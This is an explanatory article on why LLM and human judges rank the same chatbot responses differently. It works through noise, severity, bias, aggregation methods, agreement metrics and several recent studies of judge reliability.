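# Why Judges Rank the Same Responses Differently: Capability, Noise, Bias and the Limits of Aggregation

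## Judges, scores and rankings

In the evaluation of AI systems, a judge is a person or a model that reads responses and rates their quality. The responses usually come from several systems answering the same prompts, such as rival chatbots or successive versions of one chatbot. An evaluator collects many verdicts from the judge and uses them to rank the systems. Two judges who read the same responses often produce different rankings. One of them may be worse at telling good answers from bad ones, may rate the same response differently on each reading, or may consistently favor one system's style. An evaluator can rarely tell from the rankings alone which of these has happened, and each calls for a different remedy. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge reduces the effect of inconsistent ratings but doesn't correct a consistent preference for one style.

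Human judges are slow and expensive, so large language models (LLMs) now do much of the judging. Li, Dong and colleagues survey this shift in *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024). Developers use the LLMs' rankings to choose between differently fine-tuned versions of one base model, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, and that choice can determine which version the public gets. Arena, the company behind a public site where visitors vote between anonymous chatbot answers, introduced automatic scores in July 2026 that rank a new model in under an hour. Arena recommends using them to shortlist candidates before a full human vote.

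Developers also use judges to train models. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) point out in *JuStRank* that alignment training and the production of synthetic training data often rely on a judge to pick the better of two responses. The preferred response stays in the data set or earns the model a reward, so the trained model learns to produce whatever the judge overvalues. In November 2026, Arena reported a gain of 50 points on its own rating scale from reinforcement learning in which the only reward came from an agent that used and judged the finished applications.

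### Two ways of asking for a verdict

Much of today's practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), which tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. Six models answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and 58 expert-level labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. GPT-4's agreement with the experts rose from about 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for pairs with a large gap in performance.

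Those figures describe judges that developers have long since replaced, but researchers still use the procedure. Zheng and colleagues noticed that their judges tended to favour whichever response came first, so they ran each comparison twice, swapping the order, and counted a win only when the same response won both times. Han and Kim (2026) apply the same rule to five recent judges in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*.

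In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pointwise scoring requires fewer judgments. With four systems and 100 prompts, it takes 400 scores, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 1,200 verdicts, and the gap widens with more systems. Many benchmarks therefore compare each system only with one fixed reference system.

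Pairwise comparison has the advantage when differences are subtle, because the judge doesn't have to apply a scale consistently. The evidence on which form ranks systems better is mixed. Gao and colleagues measured agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking at an equal number of queries, and found pointwise scoring slightly ahead for strong judges and pairwise comparison well ahead for weak ones. In Gera and colleagues' tests, most LLM judges did better with numeric or verbal scores than with comparisons against a reference model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, strongly favored pairwise comparison, but evaluated the methods by how little the judges' individual preferences blur the differences between systems. These findings can all be true because judges can agree more with one another without agreeing more with human voters.

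An evaluator can turn pointwise scores into pairwise verdicts by picking the response with the higher score. But Li and colleagues warn that an LLM judge may score one response 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when comparing them side by side.

### From verdicts to a ranking

With pointwise scores the usual method is the mean: average each system's scores over all prompts and sort. With pairwise verdicts one can count the share of comparisons that each system wins, or fit the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assigns each system a positive number, its strength. If system A has strength a and system B has strength b, then

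P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A system three times as strong as its opponent should win 75% of their comparisons. Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 60 of 100, while A and C are never compared. Strengths of 4.5, 1.5 and 1 reproduce both results and imply that A would beat C about 82% of the time. Usually no set of strengths fits a larger data set exactly, so fitting means choosing the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Han and Kim count a tie as half a win for each side.

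The Bradley–Terry model is convenient because it assumes that one number per system is enough, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Li and colleagues note that LLM judges sometimes produce such cycles. Chatbot Arena adopted Bradley–Terry in December 2023, but *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) reports that researchers there found it accurate only when every system had a similar number of comparisons. A new system with few comparisons could look stronger than it was. The choice of method matters little when a judge compares every pair of systems on every prompt. In that setting, Gao and colleagues got mostly the same rankings from Bradley–Terry and from simple win shares.

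### Agreement on rankings, agreement on verdicts

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. Take every pair of systems, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. Suppose one judge ranks four systems A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six pairs, only B and C change places, so

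tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A variant, tau-b, allows for ties. The measure is coarse when there are few systems. Han and Kim's nine systems form 36 pairs, so a change from agreement to disagreement on four pairs lowers tau from 0.89 to 0.67.

Cohen's kappa applies to single verdicts. Two judges who both pick the first response most of the time will agree often even if neither reads a word, and kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

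kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges compare 100 pairs of responses and agree on 80. If each picks the first response 50 times, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. If each picks the first response 88 times, chance alone would give about 79% agreement, and kappa is only 0.05. Kappa is usually considered fair from 0.2 to 0.4, moderate from 0.4 to 0.6, and substantial from 0.6 upwards. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges for tool-using AI agents, uses the same ranges.

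How ties are treated matters as much as the correction for chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance correction alone can hardly explain so low a value, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. More likely, their percentage excludes cases the human called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them. The 2023 data support this explanation. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, GPT-4's agreement with the experts on the first turn fell from 85% to 66%. Random verdicts would agree 33% of the time, so the corrected value is about 0.49.

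A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. A ranking depends on where the errors fall, as Gera and colleagues stress, and a count of errors doesn't show that. Suppose A's response is truly better on 60 of 100 prompts and B's is better on the other 40. One judge gets 30% of the verdicts wrong in each group. It wrongly gives 18 prompts to B and 12 to A, so A still leads, 54 to 46. A second judge is more accurate, with only 15 verdicts wrong, but all 15 favor B, so it wrongly ranks B ahead, 55 to 45.

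Some real judges resemble the careless judge. Han and Kim, like Chatbot Arena, call one vote between two responses a battle. On their battles, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a kappa of only 0.27 with the human voters, but its ranking of the nine systems has a tau of 0.89 with theirs. The voters may account for part of the low kappa, since each battle has only one user's vote. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, shows the same gap between pairs of AI judges, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.46 on labels and Spearman correlations (a measure related to tau) of 0.64 to 0.89 on the system rankings.

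Gao and colleagues and Gera and colleagues both found that the judges with the best verdicts were not always the best at ranking systems, so anyone who needs a ranking has to check it directly. *DV-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on data visualisation, compares its judge with humans separately on rubric items, on whole tasks and on the final leaderboard.

### A simple model of a score

To see why some errors move a ranking and others leave it alone, it helps to split a score into four parts:

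score = quality + judge severity + judge-specific preference for this system + noise

Quality belongs to the system. Severity belongs to the judge and shifts all its scores by the same amount, downwards for a harsh judge and upwards for a lenient one. The preference, or judge idiosyncrasy, belongs to one judge and one system together: it is a stable liking or dislike beyond the judge's general severity. Noise is whatever changes at random when the judge repeats the judgment. (Anand works with a fuller version in which the prompts contribute variation of their own.)

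The table gives the mean scores of four systems from three invented judges on a ten-point scale, with the noise set to zero.

| System | Quality | Judge 1: severity 0 | Judge 2: severity −2 | Judge 3: severity +1, and +1.5 for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ranking | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, C, B, D |

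Judge 2 scores every system two points below Judge 1, but their rankings are identical because subtracting a constant from every score cannot change the order. Judge 3's leniency doesn't affect the ranking either, but the extra 1.5 points for C exceed the one-point gap in quality between B and C, so C moves above B. Tau between Judge 3 and either of the others drops to 0.67. A stays above C because it leads by two points. An idiosyncrasy of a given size therefore reorders systems of similar quality, which are often the ones an evaluator most wants to tell apart.

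If Judge 3's individual scores also had random noise of about a point, averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the noise to about a tenth of a point, but the 1.5 points for C would remain. Pairwise comparison cancels out severity, which affects both responses equally, but the preference for C remains.

In practice, judges can differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 Portuguese-language student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points, although every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant shift in a judge's scores doesn't affect correlations or rank statistics, but it can change whether a student reaches a fixed pass mark. It can also change the order of a leaderboard on which different judges have scored different systems. If only Judge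 2 had scored A and only Judge 3 had scored B, B would lead by 7 to 5 solely because Judge 3 is more lenient.

The model also assumes that severity shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, but real judges may stretch or squeeze the scale. Suppose A's responses always deserve a 3, while half of B's deserve a 1 and half a 4, so that A is ahead by 3 to 2.5 on average. A judge who turns 3s into 2s and 4s into 5s but leaves 1s unchanged, whichever system wrote the response, puts B ahead by 3 to 2. According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a judge that treats all systems the same way is enough to recover the ranking when there are two score levels, but this is not guaranteed with three or more.

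The column headed "Quality" makes the hardest assumption without stating it, because it presupposes a standard and people may disagree about which one to use. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure of helpfulness. Arena's voters apply their own standards, and in July 2026 the company added a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account. If the intended standard is accuracy and C is merely charmingly written, Judge 3's extra 1.5 points are a bias, but if the standard is what users enjoy reading, Judge 3 may be right and the other two judges may share an error. Han and Kim found that two larger Anthropic models agreed less with the voters than the cheaper Haiku did, but they decline to conclude that the larger models judged worse, because the votes record preference and not correctness.

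## How far rankings move when the judge changes

A judge can disagree with people on many single verdicts and still rank the systems in nearly the same order, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the Arena voters. Han and Kim tested whether this is the normal case, as researchers often assume. They preregistered their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting the verdicts used in their results. They predicted that the median judge would have a kappa below 0.6 with the voters but a tau above 0.8 with the voters' ranking. The median kappa was below 0.6, at 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, and the five judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

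### Five judges on the same battles

The battles came from a public release of Chatbot Arena votes from April to July 2025. Han and Kim kept single-turn battles in which the user had chosen one of the two responses. They selected nine systems that had faced each other often enough and used 4,000 battles between 33 pairs of them. Each judge saw the request and both responses without the systems' names, wrote a brief justification and answered A, B or tie.

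The human votes gave a statistically clear winner in 23 of the 33 pairs. For each judge, the table shows how many of those 23 pairs also had a clear winner, and how often that winner matched the voters' choice.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with voters' ranking | Clear winner found (of 23 pairs) | Same winner as voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
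| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku each reversed the voters' order on two of the 36 pairs in the full ranking. Sonnet and Opus each reversed six, and Luna reversed 15. A random ranking would reverse 18 on average.

A likely reason for the differences is how the judges scored Anthropic's systems. The nine systems included three older Claude models, which the voters ranked seventh, eighth and ninth. Luna's scores for them were about 25 percentage points higher than the voters', Opus's about 10 points higher, and Haiku's about 10 points lower. Opus's and Haiku's scores affected the ranking very differently because lower scores can't push the last three systems any further down, while higher scores can lift them past others. Opus and Sonnet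 both moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth.

Tau alone could not have revealed these preferences. Han and Kim simulated judges that tied and agreed with voters as often as the real ones did, but whose disagreements were random. Every real judge's tau, even Luna's, was within the simulated range. With only nine systems, a low tau can come from random errors as easily as from bias, and only the comparison by provider showed that the disagreements followed a pattern.

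Luna's result may also have a technical explanation, since it ran with reasoning turned off while Opus and Sonnet used a little. Without Luna the median tau rises to 0.78, still short of the prediction. The registered plan included a sixth judge, an open-weight model, which the researchers dropped after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They say this was because they didn't open another hosting account. Deviations of this kind usually weaken a preregistered result, but here even a perfect tau from the sixth judge would have brought the median only to 0.78.

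### What a second judge adds

An evaluator without human labels doesn't know whether their judge resembles Haiku or Luna. Evaluators often check by repeating the comparison with a judge from another provider and keeping only the conclusions that both reach. Han and Kim tried this with their three low-cost judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. They measured precision, the share of clear conclusions that match the voters', and coverage, the share of the 23 pairs that get a clear conclusion. Average precision rose from 0.80 with a single judge to 0.90 when two judges had to agree.

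That average combines two opposite cases. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on the same 22 of 23 pairs, so combining them changed nothing. Luna reached 14 clear conclusions, and seven were wrong. Requiring Haiku's agreement removed six of the wrong ones and kept all seven right ones, which raised precision from 0.50 to 0.88. The whole gain came from filtering out the errors of one poorly aligned judge. For an evaluator who had started with Haiku, adding Luna would have lowered precision from 0.96 to 0.88 and coverage from all 23 pairs to eight.

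All three judges shared one wrong conclusion, which no combination of them could have caught. Han and Kim conclude that a second judge can help screen for an unreliable one but can't replace human validation. The evaluator can tell from the 35% coverage that the two judges differ badly, but not which of them is unreliable. A majority vote of all five judges didn't solve the problem either, as its tau of 0.78 was lower than that of Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

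More verdicts from the same judge would not have helped it match the voters much more often. The researchers drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles per pair and looked for the smallest size at which a judge picked the voters' overall winner at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 battles on 22 of the 23 pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. Sonnet missed the 95% mark at every sample size on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

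The low-cost judges also tended to disagree with the voter on the same battles. In the 2,351 battles where all three picked a winner, all three contradicted the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The gap may reflect correlated errors among the judges, which limit what a panel can correct, or the voters' own mistakes, since each battle has only one vote. Suppose three flawless judges face a voter who picks the worse response one time in five. All three will contradict the voter in 20% of battles, while independence would predict 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Han and Kim suspect that voter noise explains a good part of their result, because the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion once the votes were averaged over each pair. They call the pattern co-occurring disagreement, not shared error.

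### Why many disagreements can leave a ranking intact

A much larger comparison, JuStRank (Gera et al., December 2024), gives the optimistic view some support. JuStRank tested 48 judges on the responses of 63 systems to 500 prompts. Forty of the judges were ten LLMs, each prompted in four ways, and the other eight were reward models, which are trained to give a response a single quality score. The best judge reached a tau of 0.83 with the Chatbot Arena ranking, and the tenth-best model reached 0.78. These figures are somewhat flattering because they show each model with the prompt and aggregation method that worked best for it.

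Two judges with the same tau can also have different rankings. A tau of 0.82 means that a judge reverses 9% of the pairs. If two such judges reverse entirely different pairs, they disagree with each other on 18%, and the tau between them is 0.64.

Gera and colleagues identified one kind of disagreement that does not harm a ranking. Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer the stronger of two systems more than 90% of the time when human voters preferred it about 80% of the time. A judge that picks system A in 90 of 100 battles when the voters picked it in 80 must disagree with the voters in at least ten battles, but A still wins, by a larger margin. The researchers call this decisiveness, and more decisive judges tended to rank systems better (a correlation of 0.55 with tau). They offer two possible explanations but cannot choose between them. One is that Arena's votes come from many people with different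 tastes, which pulls the human win rates towards 50%. The other is that the judges may recognize strong systems by superficial features of their responses.

After correcting for decisiveness, they measured how much each judge still favored or penalized each system compared with the human win rates. Judges with larger remaining biases ranked systems less accurately, with a correlation of −0.56. Most judges overrated Athene-70B so strongly that many of them placed it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. This bias was almost unrelated to decisiveness, so counting disagreements with voters mixes harmless decisiveness with harmful bias. The provider preferences in Han and Kim's study are not corrected for decisiveness, so some of Haiku's apparent harshness towards the last-placed Claude systems may just be decisiveness.

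### Same responses, different judge setup

An evaluator can change the judge by giving the same model different instructions. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used this approach on answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult coding and mathematics questions. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers under eight sets of instructions, which varied in whether they used the benchmark's usual criteria or put accuracy first, whether they asked for reasoning before the verdict or only the verdict label, and whether they included a note describing the task as coding assistance.

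Yorke also reran every setup unchanged to see how much the results would vary between identical runs. With the default instructions, a rerun changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Most of these prompts moved into or out of a tie, and only 2% of all prompts switched from one winner to the other. GPT-4.1 mini's score, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved by only about a point because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

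The table compares each change of judge with the default. The third column shows the share of outcomes that changed, minus the share that would have changed in a rerun of the default.

| Change to the judge | Outcomes changed | Beyond an unchanged rerun | Change in GPT-4.1 mini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first criteria | 26.9% | 6.7 points | −0.5 |
| Verdict label only | 41.6% | 28.2 points | −4.1 |
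| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 38.3% | 19.0 points | 0.2 (direction not given) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35.0% | 15.7 points | −4.0 |

Switching the judge to Gemini changed more outcomes than switching to Claude, but hardly moved the score. Asking the judge for only a label, without reasoning, lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 53.5 to 49.4, leaving it practically level with o3-mini instead of narrowly ahead. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. The missing reasoning may not be the only cause, because the label-only instructions also left out the request to write a reference answer and check for errors.

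The Claude and Gemini comparisons rest on one run each, from May 2026, and used different generation settings. Yorke also chose two systems of nearly equal strength, which makes changed outcomes more common, but near-equality is normal on a crowded leaderboard. When Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models using Arena-Hard's own scoring method, three unchanged runs of the default judge put it 11th, 7th and 11th. Several neighboring models were within about two points of it. A move of four places after a change of judge could therefore be noise alone.

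To find out whether a new judge adds more variation than a rerun, one can measure both on the same scale. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, did this for their benchmark of language models for the German public sector. GPT-4o mini scored 200 responses per task ten times each, and the scores of one response had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality measured. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 score the same responses as one another. Across the three judges, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221, or two to four times as large. (The paper describes this as a ratio of variances. In variances the ratio is about 5 to 17.)

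Differences in severity explain some of that spread. On faithfulness to the source text, Mistral's average score was 0.90 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.82. But differences in severity alone would leave the responses in the same order, so they can't explain why the judges' rank correlations were only 0.43 to 0.68. Dalerci and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini called an answer unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. They compared the judges on single responses and used GPT-4o mini alone for the leaderboard. Their figures therefore show that changing the judge affects a given score more than a rerun does, but not how many of the 39 models would change places on the leaderboard under a different judge.

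### Wide gaps and close systems

The number of systems that change places depends largely on how far apart the systems are. Gao and colleagues recalculated tau using only pairs of systems with similar Chatbot Arena ratings. They left out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped, so the human votes still gave a clear order for each remaining pair. Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge on one set of prompts, tau dropped by 0.25 when the comparison was limited to pairs within about 40 rating points.

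On Arena's scale, a lead of 40 points means that the stronger system wins about 56% of the votes, so a judge can reverse the order by favoring the weaker system by about six percentage points. Han and Kim measured how each of their five judges treated the systems of five providers, and 22 of those 25 preferences were larger than six points. Those that favor the stronger system only widen its lead, but the others are large enough to reverse a close pair. Reversing a pair that the voters split 80 to 20 would take a preference of 30 points, which is more than even Luna showed for Anthropic's systems.

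*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to explain why verdicts on close pairs reveal so little about a judge. If two strengths are 1.1 and 1, the stronger side should win 52% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker side is hardly surprising. If the strengths are 9 and 1, the stronger side should win 90% of the time. A verdict for the weaker side is then only one-ninth as likely as one for the stronger, and repeated errors of this kind distort the whole scale. The paper also simulates judges that all agree with the human verdict on exactly 60% of comparisons and differ only in where their errors fall. The rankings got much worse as the errors moved from close pairs to distant ones.

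Brocai and Becker found the same pattern when six small models compared school texts by readability and student essays by quality. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after the order of the two texts was swapped on 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. But the two models' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with Spearman correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of model and text collection, consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking quality. On the closest quarter, the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Twelve combinations are few, and texts from schools may differ from chatbot answers. They also note that close pairs matter more when the purpose is to separate the leading systems.

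Human experts have the same difficulty near a dividing line. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% if they had decided at random. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34, slightly higher than Flash-Lite's with the Arena voters.

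Each NeurIPS committee accepted roughly 23% of the papers, and the other committee rejected about half of those. On this evidence, 50.6% of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its reviews, which agrees with a smaller experiment in 2014. The analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. A committee decides on each paper once, whereas a chatbot's place in a ranking is based on an average of hundreds of verdicts, so some of the disagreement at NeurIPS may be noise that repeated reviews would average out. The experiment can't separate that noise from lasting differences in what the reviewers value.

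A ranking of chatbots will probably stay the same under a new judge if the gaps between systems are clearly larger than the differences in how the two judges treat them. Gaps that large are rare at the top of a leaderboard, and in the CyclicJudge experiments on MT-Bench, even first place depended on which model was the judge.

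## How a less capable judge changes the ranking

A less capable judge can distort a ranking in two ways. It may fail to notice which response is better, so its verdicts are close to guesses. Or it may believe a wrong answer and mark down the systems that give the right one. Collecting more verdicts reduces the uncertainty caused by guessing, but a false belief can produce the same wrong ranking on every rerun.

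### When the judge cannot see the difference

Suppose system A's response is better than system B's on 70 of 100 prompts, and the judge has the same chance of picking the better response on every prompt, whichever system wrote it. A judge that is right 90% of the time gives A 66 wins on average, 63 from the 70 prompts where A is better and 3 from the other 30. A judge that is right 60% of the time gives A 54. A still leads on average, but by 8 wins instead of 32, and the judge's random errors would put B ahead about 18% of the time. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportion, that risk falls below 1%.

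In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ranked language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using a simulated judge in place of the answer key. The judge had the correct answer to only 60% of the questions and a random wrong answer to the rest, yet it reproduced the true ranking almost perfectly. With four options per question, such a judge would give a system that is right 90% of the time a score of about 55%, and one that is right 80% of the time about 51%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to less than five, but the better system still scores higher.

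*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) proposes combining several judges' results with a statistical model that gives less weight to judges that barely separate the systems. This relies on each judge's errors being unrelated to which system it is judging.

### When the judge believes a wrong answer

Suppose a judge marks two systems' answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own. The judge is right on 80 questions. Both systems are right on those 80, system A is right on 5 more, and system B is right on 15 more.

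| | Judge is right (80 questions) | Judge is wrong (20 questions) | Truly correct | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 right, all accepted | 5 right but rejected, 15 wrong but accepted | 85 | 95 |
| B | 80 right, all accepted | 15 right but rejected, 5 wrong but accepted | 95 | 85 |

B is the better system by 10 points, but the judge scores it 10 points lower. Asking 10,000 questions of the same kind instead of 100 would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

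Dorner and colleagues prove the general result as their Proposition 1. If the questions have two possible answers, and every system is right wherever the judge is right, then the judge reverses the true ranking completely. The proof splits the questions into two groups. Where the judge is right, every system agrees with it, so each system's score includes the judge's full accuracy. Where the judge is wrong, a system agrees with it only by being wrong too. All of a system's errors fall in this second group, so they all count in its favor:

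score = judge's accuracy + (1 − system's accuracy)

Each point of real improvement therefore lowers a system's score by one point. In the example, a perfect system would score 80 and a copy of the judge would score 100.

The assumption that a better system is right wherever the judge is right is rarely exactly true. Dorner and colleagues defend it as an approximation, citing work by Mania and Sra, who found that the better of two classifiers is mostly right where the weaker one is. B's score rises if it also corrects mistakes that A makes on the 80 questions the judge gets right. Suppose A is right on 75 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20, while B is right on all 80 and 8 of the other 20. The judge then gives A 90 and B 92, which is the correct order. The order reverses only when more of B's advantage comes from questions the judge gets wrong than from questions it gets right. This is most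 likely when both systems are better than the judge, because they have little room to improve on the questions the judge gets right.

The result also assumes that only two answers are possible. With more options, a judge and a system can both be wrong and still disagree. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, A scores 85 in the original example and B about 82, so the order is still wrong but the gap is smaller. Finally, the result assumes that the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. A judge that reads a worked solution may realize that its first answer was mistaken, and many open-ended tasks have no single answer to compare with.

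Dorner and colleagues also tried real models as judges. They first had GPT-4, which answered 84% of MMLU correctly, judge Claude Sonnet and several systems they created by correcting some of Claude's errors. This setup comes close to the assumptions of the proof, and GPT-4's answers badly distorted the ranking. They then had Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, judge the ten leading models on a public leaderboard. It changed the ranking heavily but did not reverse it. The simulated judge with 60% accuracy did far better than either model because its errors were random.

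### How little an agreement rate guarantees

Proposition 2 in the same paper holds regardless of why the judge makes mistakes. It depends only on the agreement rate r, the share of a system's responses on which the judge's verdict of correct or incorrect matches the truth. The judge's errors may all come from accepting wrong answers on one system, which raises its score by 1 − r, and from rejecting correct answers on another, which lowers its score by the same amount. So if only the agreement rate is known, two systems are certain to be ranked correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r).

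With r = 0.85, the judge is wrong on 15 of every 100 responses, and the correct ranking is guaranteed only when the true scores differ by more than 30 points. Suppose A is correct on 60 of 100 responses and B on 85. If the judge accepts 15 of A's wrong answers and rejects 15 of B's correct ones, A scores 75 and B scores 70. B's lead would be guaranteed only if A were correct on fewer than 55 responses.

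GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time on MT-Bench. Dorner and colleagues point out that leading models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their correct order would require more than 99% agreement on each model. That requirement covers the worst case. A judge with 85% agreement may still order close systems correctly if its errors affect them about equally, but its agreement rate doesn't show whether they do.

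### A test with computed answers

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested judges on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. They computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 records. Six systems answered the questions, all using Qwen3-14B but with different access to the literature. The best system could query the database and was right 52.6% of the time, while the worst answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time.

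Three judges marked every answer, with and without the computed answer for comparison. The table omits the smallest judge's results with the computed answers, for which the paper doesn't report a tau.

| Judge | Computed answer supplied | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Tau with true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.73 |
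| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.20 |

Without the computed answers, Qwen3-14B accepted 46% of the wrong answers and 59% of the correct ones, so it could barely tell them apart. If it had applied those rates equally to every system, the worst system would have scored about 46% and the best about 53%. Instead, it ranked the worst system first because it accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of them and also ranked that system first. One possible explanation is that the worst system's answers came from Qwen3-14B's memory, and a judge from the same family may have learned the same false figures, but the experiment doesn't test this.

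Opus's errors were also uneven across systems, but some of them did not change the ranking. Without the computed answers, Opus accepted 46.6% of the database system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched texts. This raised the database system's score from 52.6% to 66.4%, but that system already ranked first. Giving Opus the passages that the systems had retrieved raised its kappa only from 0.56 to 0.58, because a judge cannot use at most eight passages to confirm a median calculated from hundreds of papers.

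### Which upgrades helped

An evaluator with a weak judge can replace it with a larger or newer model. Yang, Hou and Yang tested both options on fixed sets of responses in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026). They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, from M2 to M2.7. They also included two models from other families for comparison.

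| Test set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs designed to mislead judges) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers, three grades) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Only the upgrade from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly helped, raising accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and producing a smaller gain on the Arena votes. No other upgrade made a difference that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the three sets of pairs. The largest Qwen3 scored slightly lower than the smallest on PandaLM and Judge's Verdict, but these differences could be due to chance.

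Judge's Verdict left little room for improvement because the best judge (kappa 0.62) already agreed with the labels about as well as the human annotators did (0.56). That doesn't explain the result on PandaLM, where the best judge reached 0.75 and the humans 0.92.

Qwen3-1.7B's errors on LLMBar were not random, although its accuracy of 46.3% was close to chance. When Yang and colleagues sampled five verdicts for each pair and took the majority, accuracy rose only to 48.2%, because the model repeated nearly all its mistakes. It may have misunderstood the same responses each time or followed a fixed habit, such as choosing whichever response came first. Accuracy near 50% therefore doesn't prove that a judge's errors will average out.

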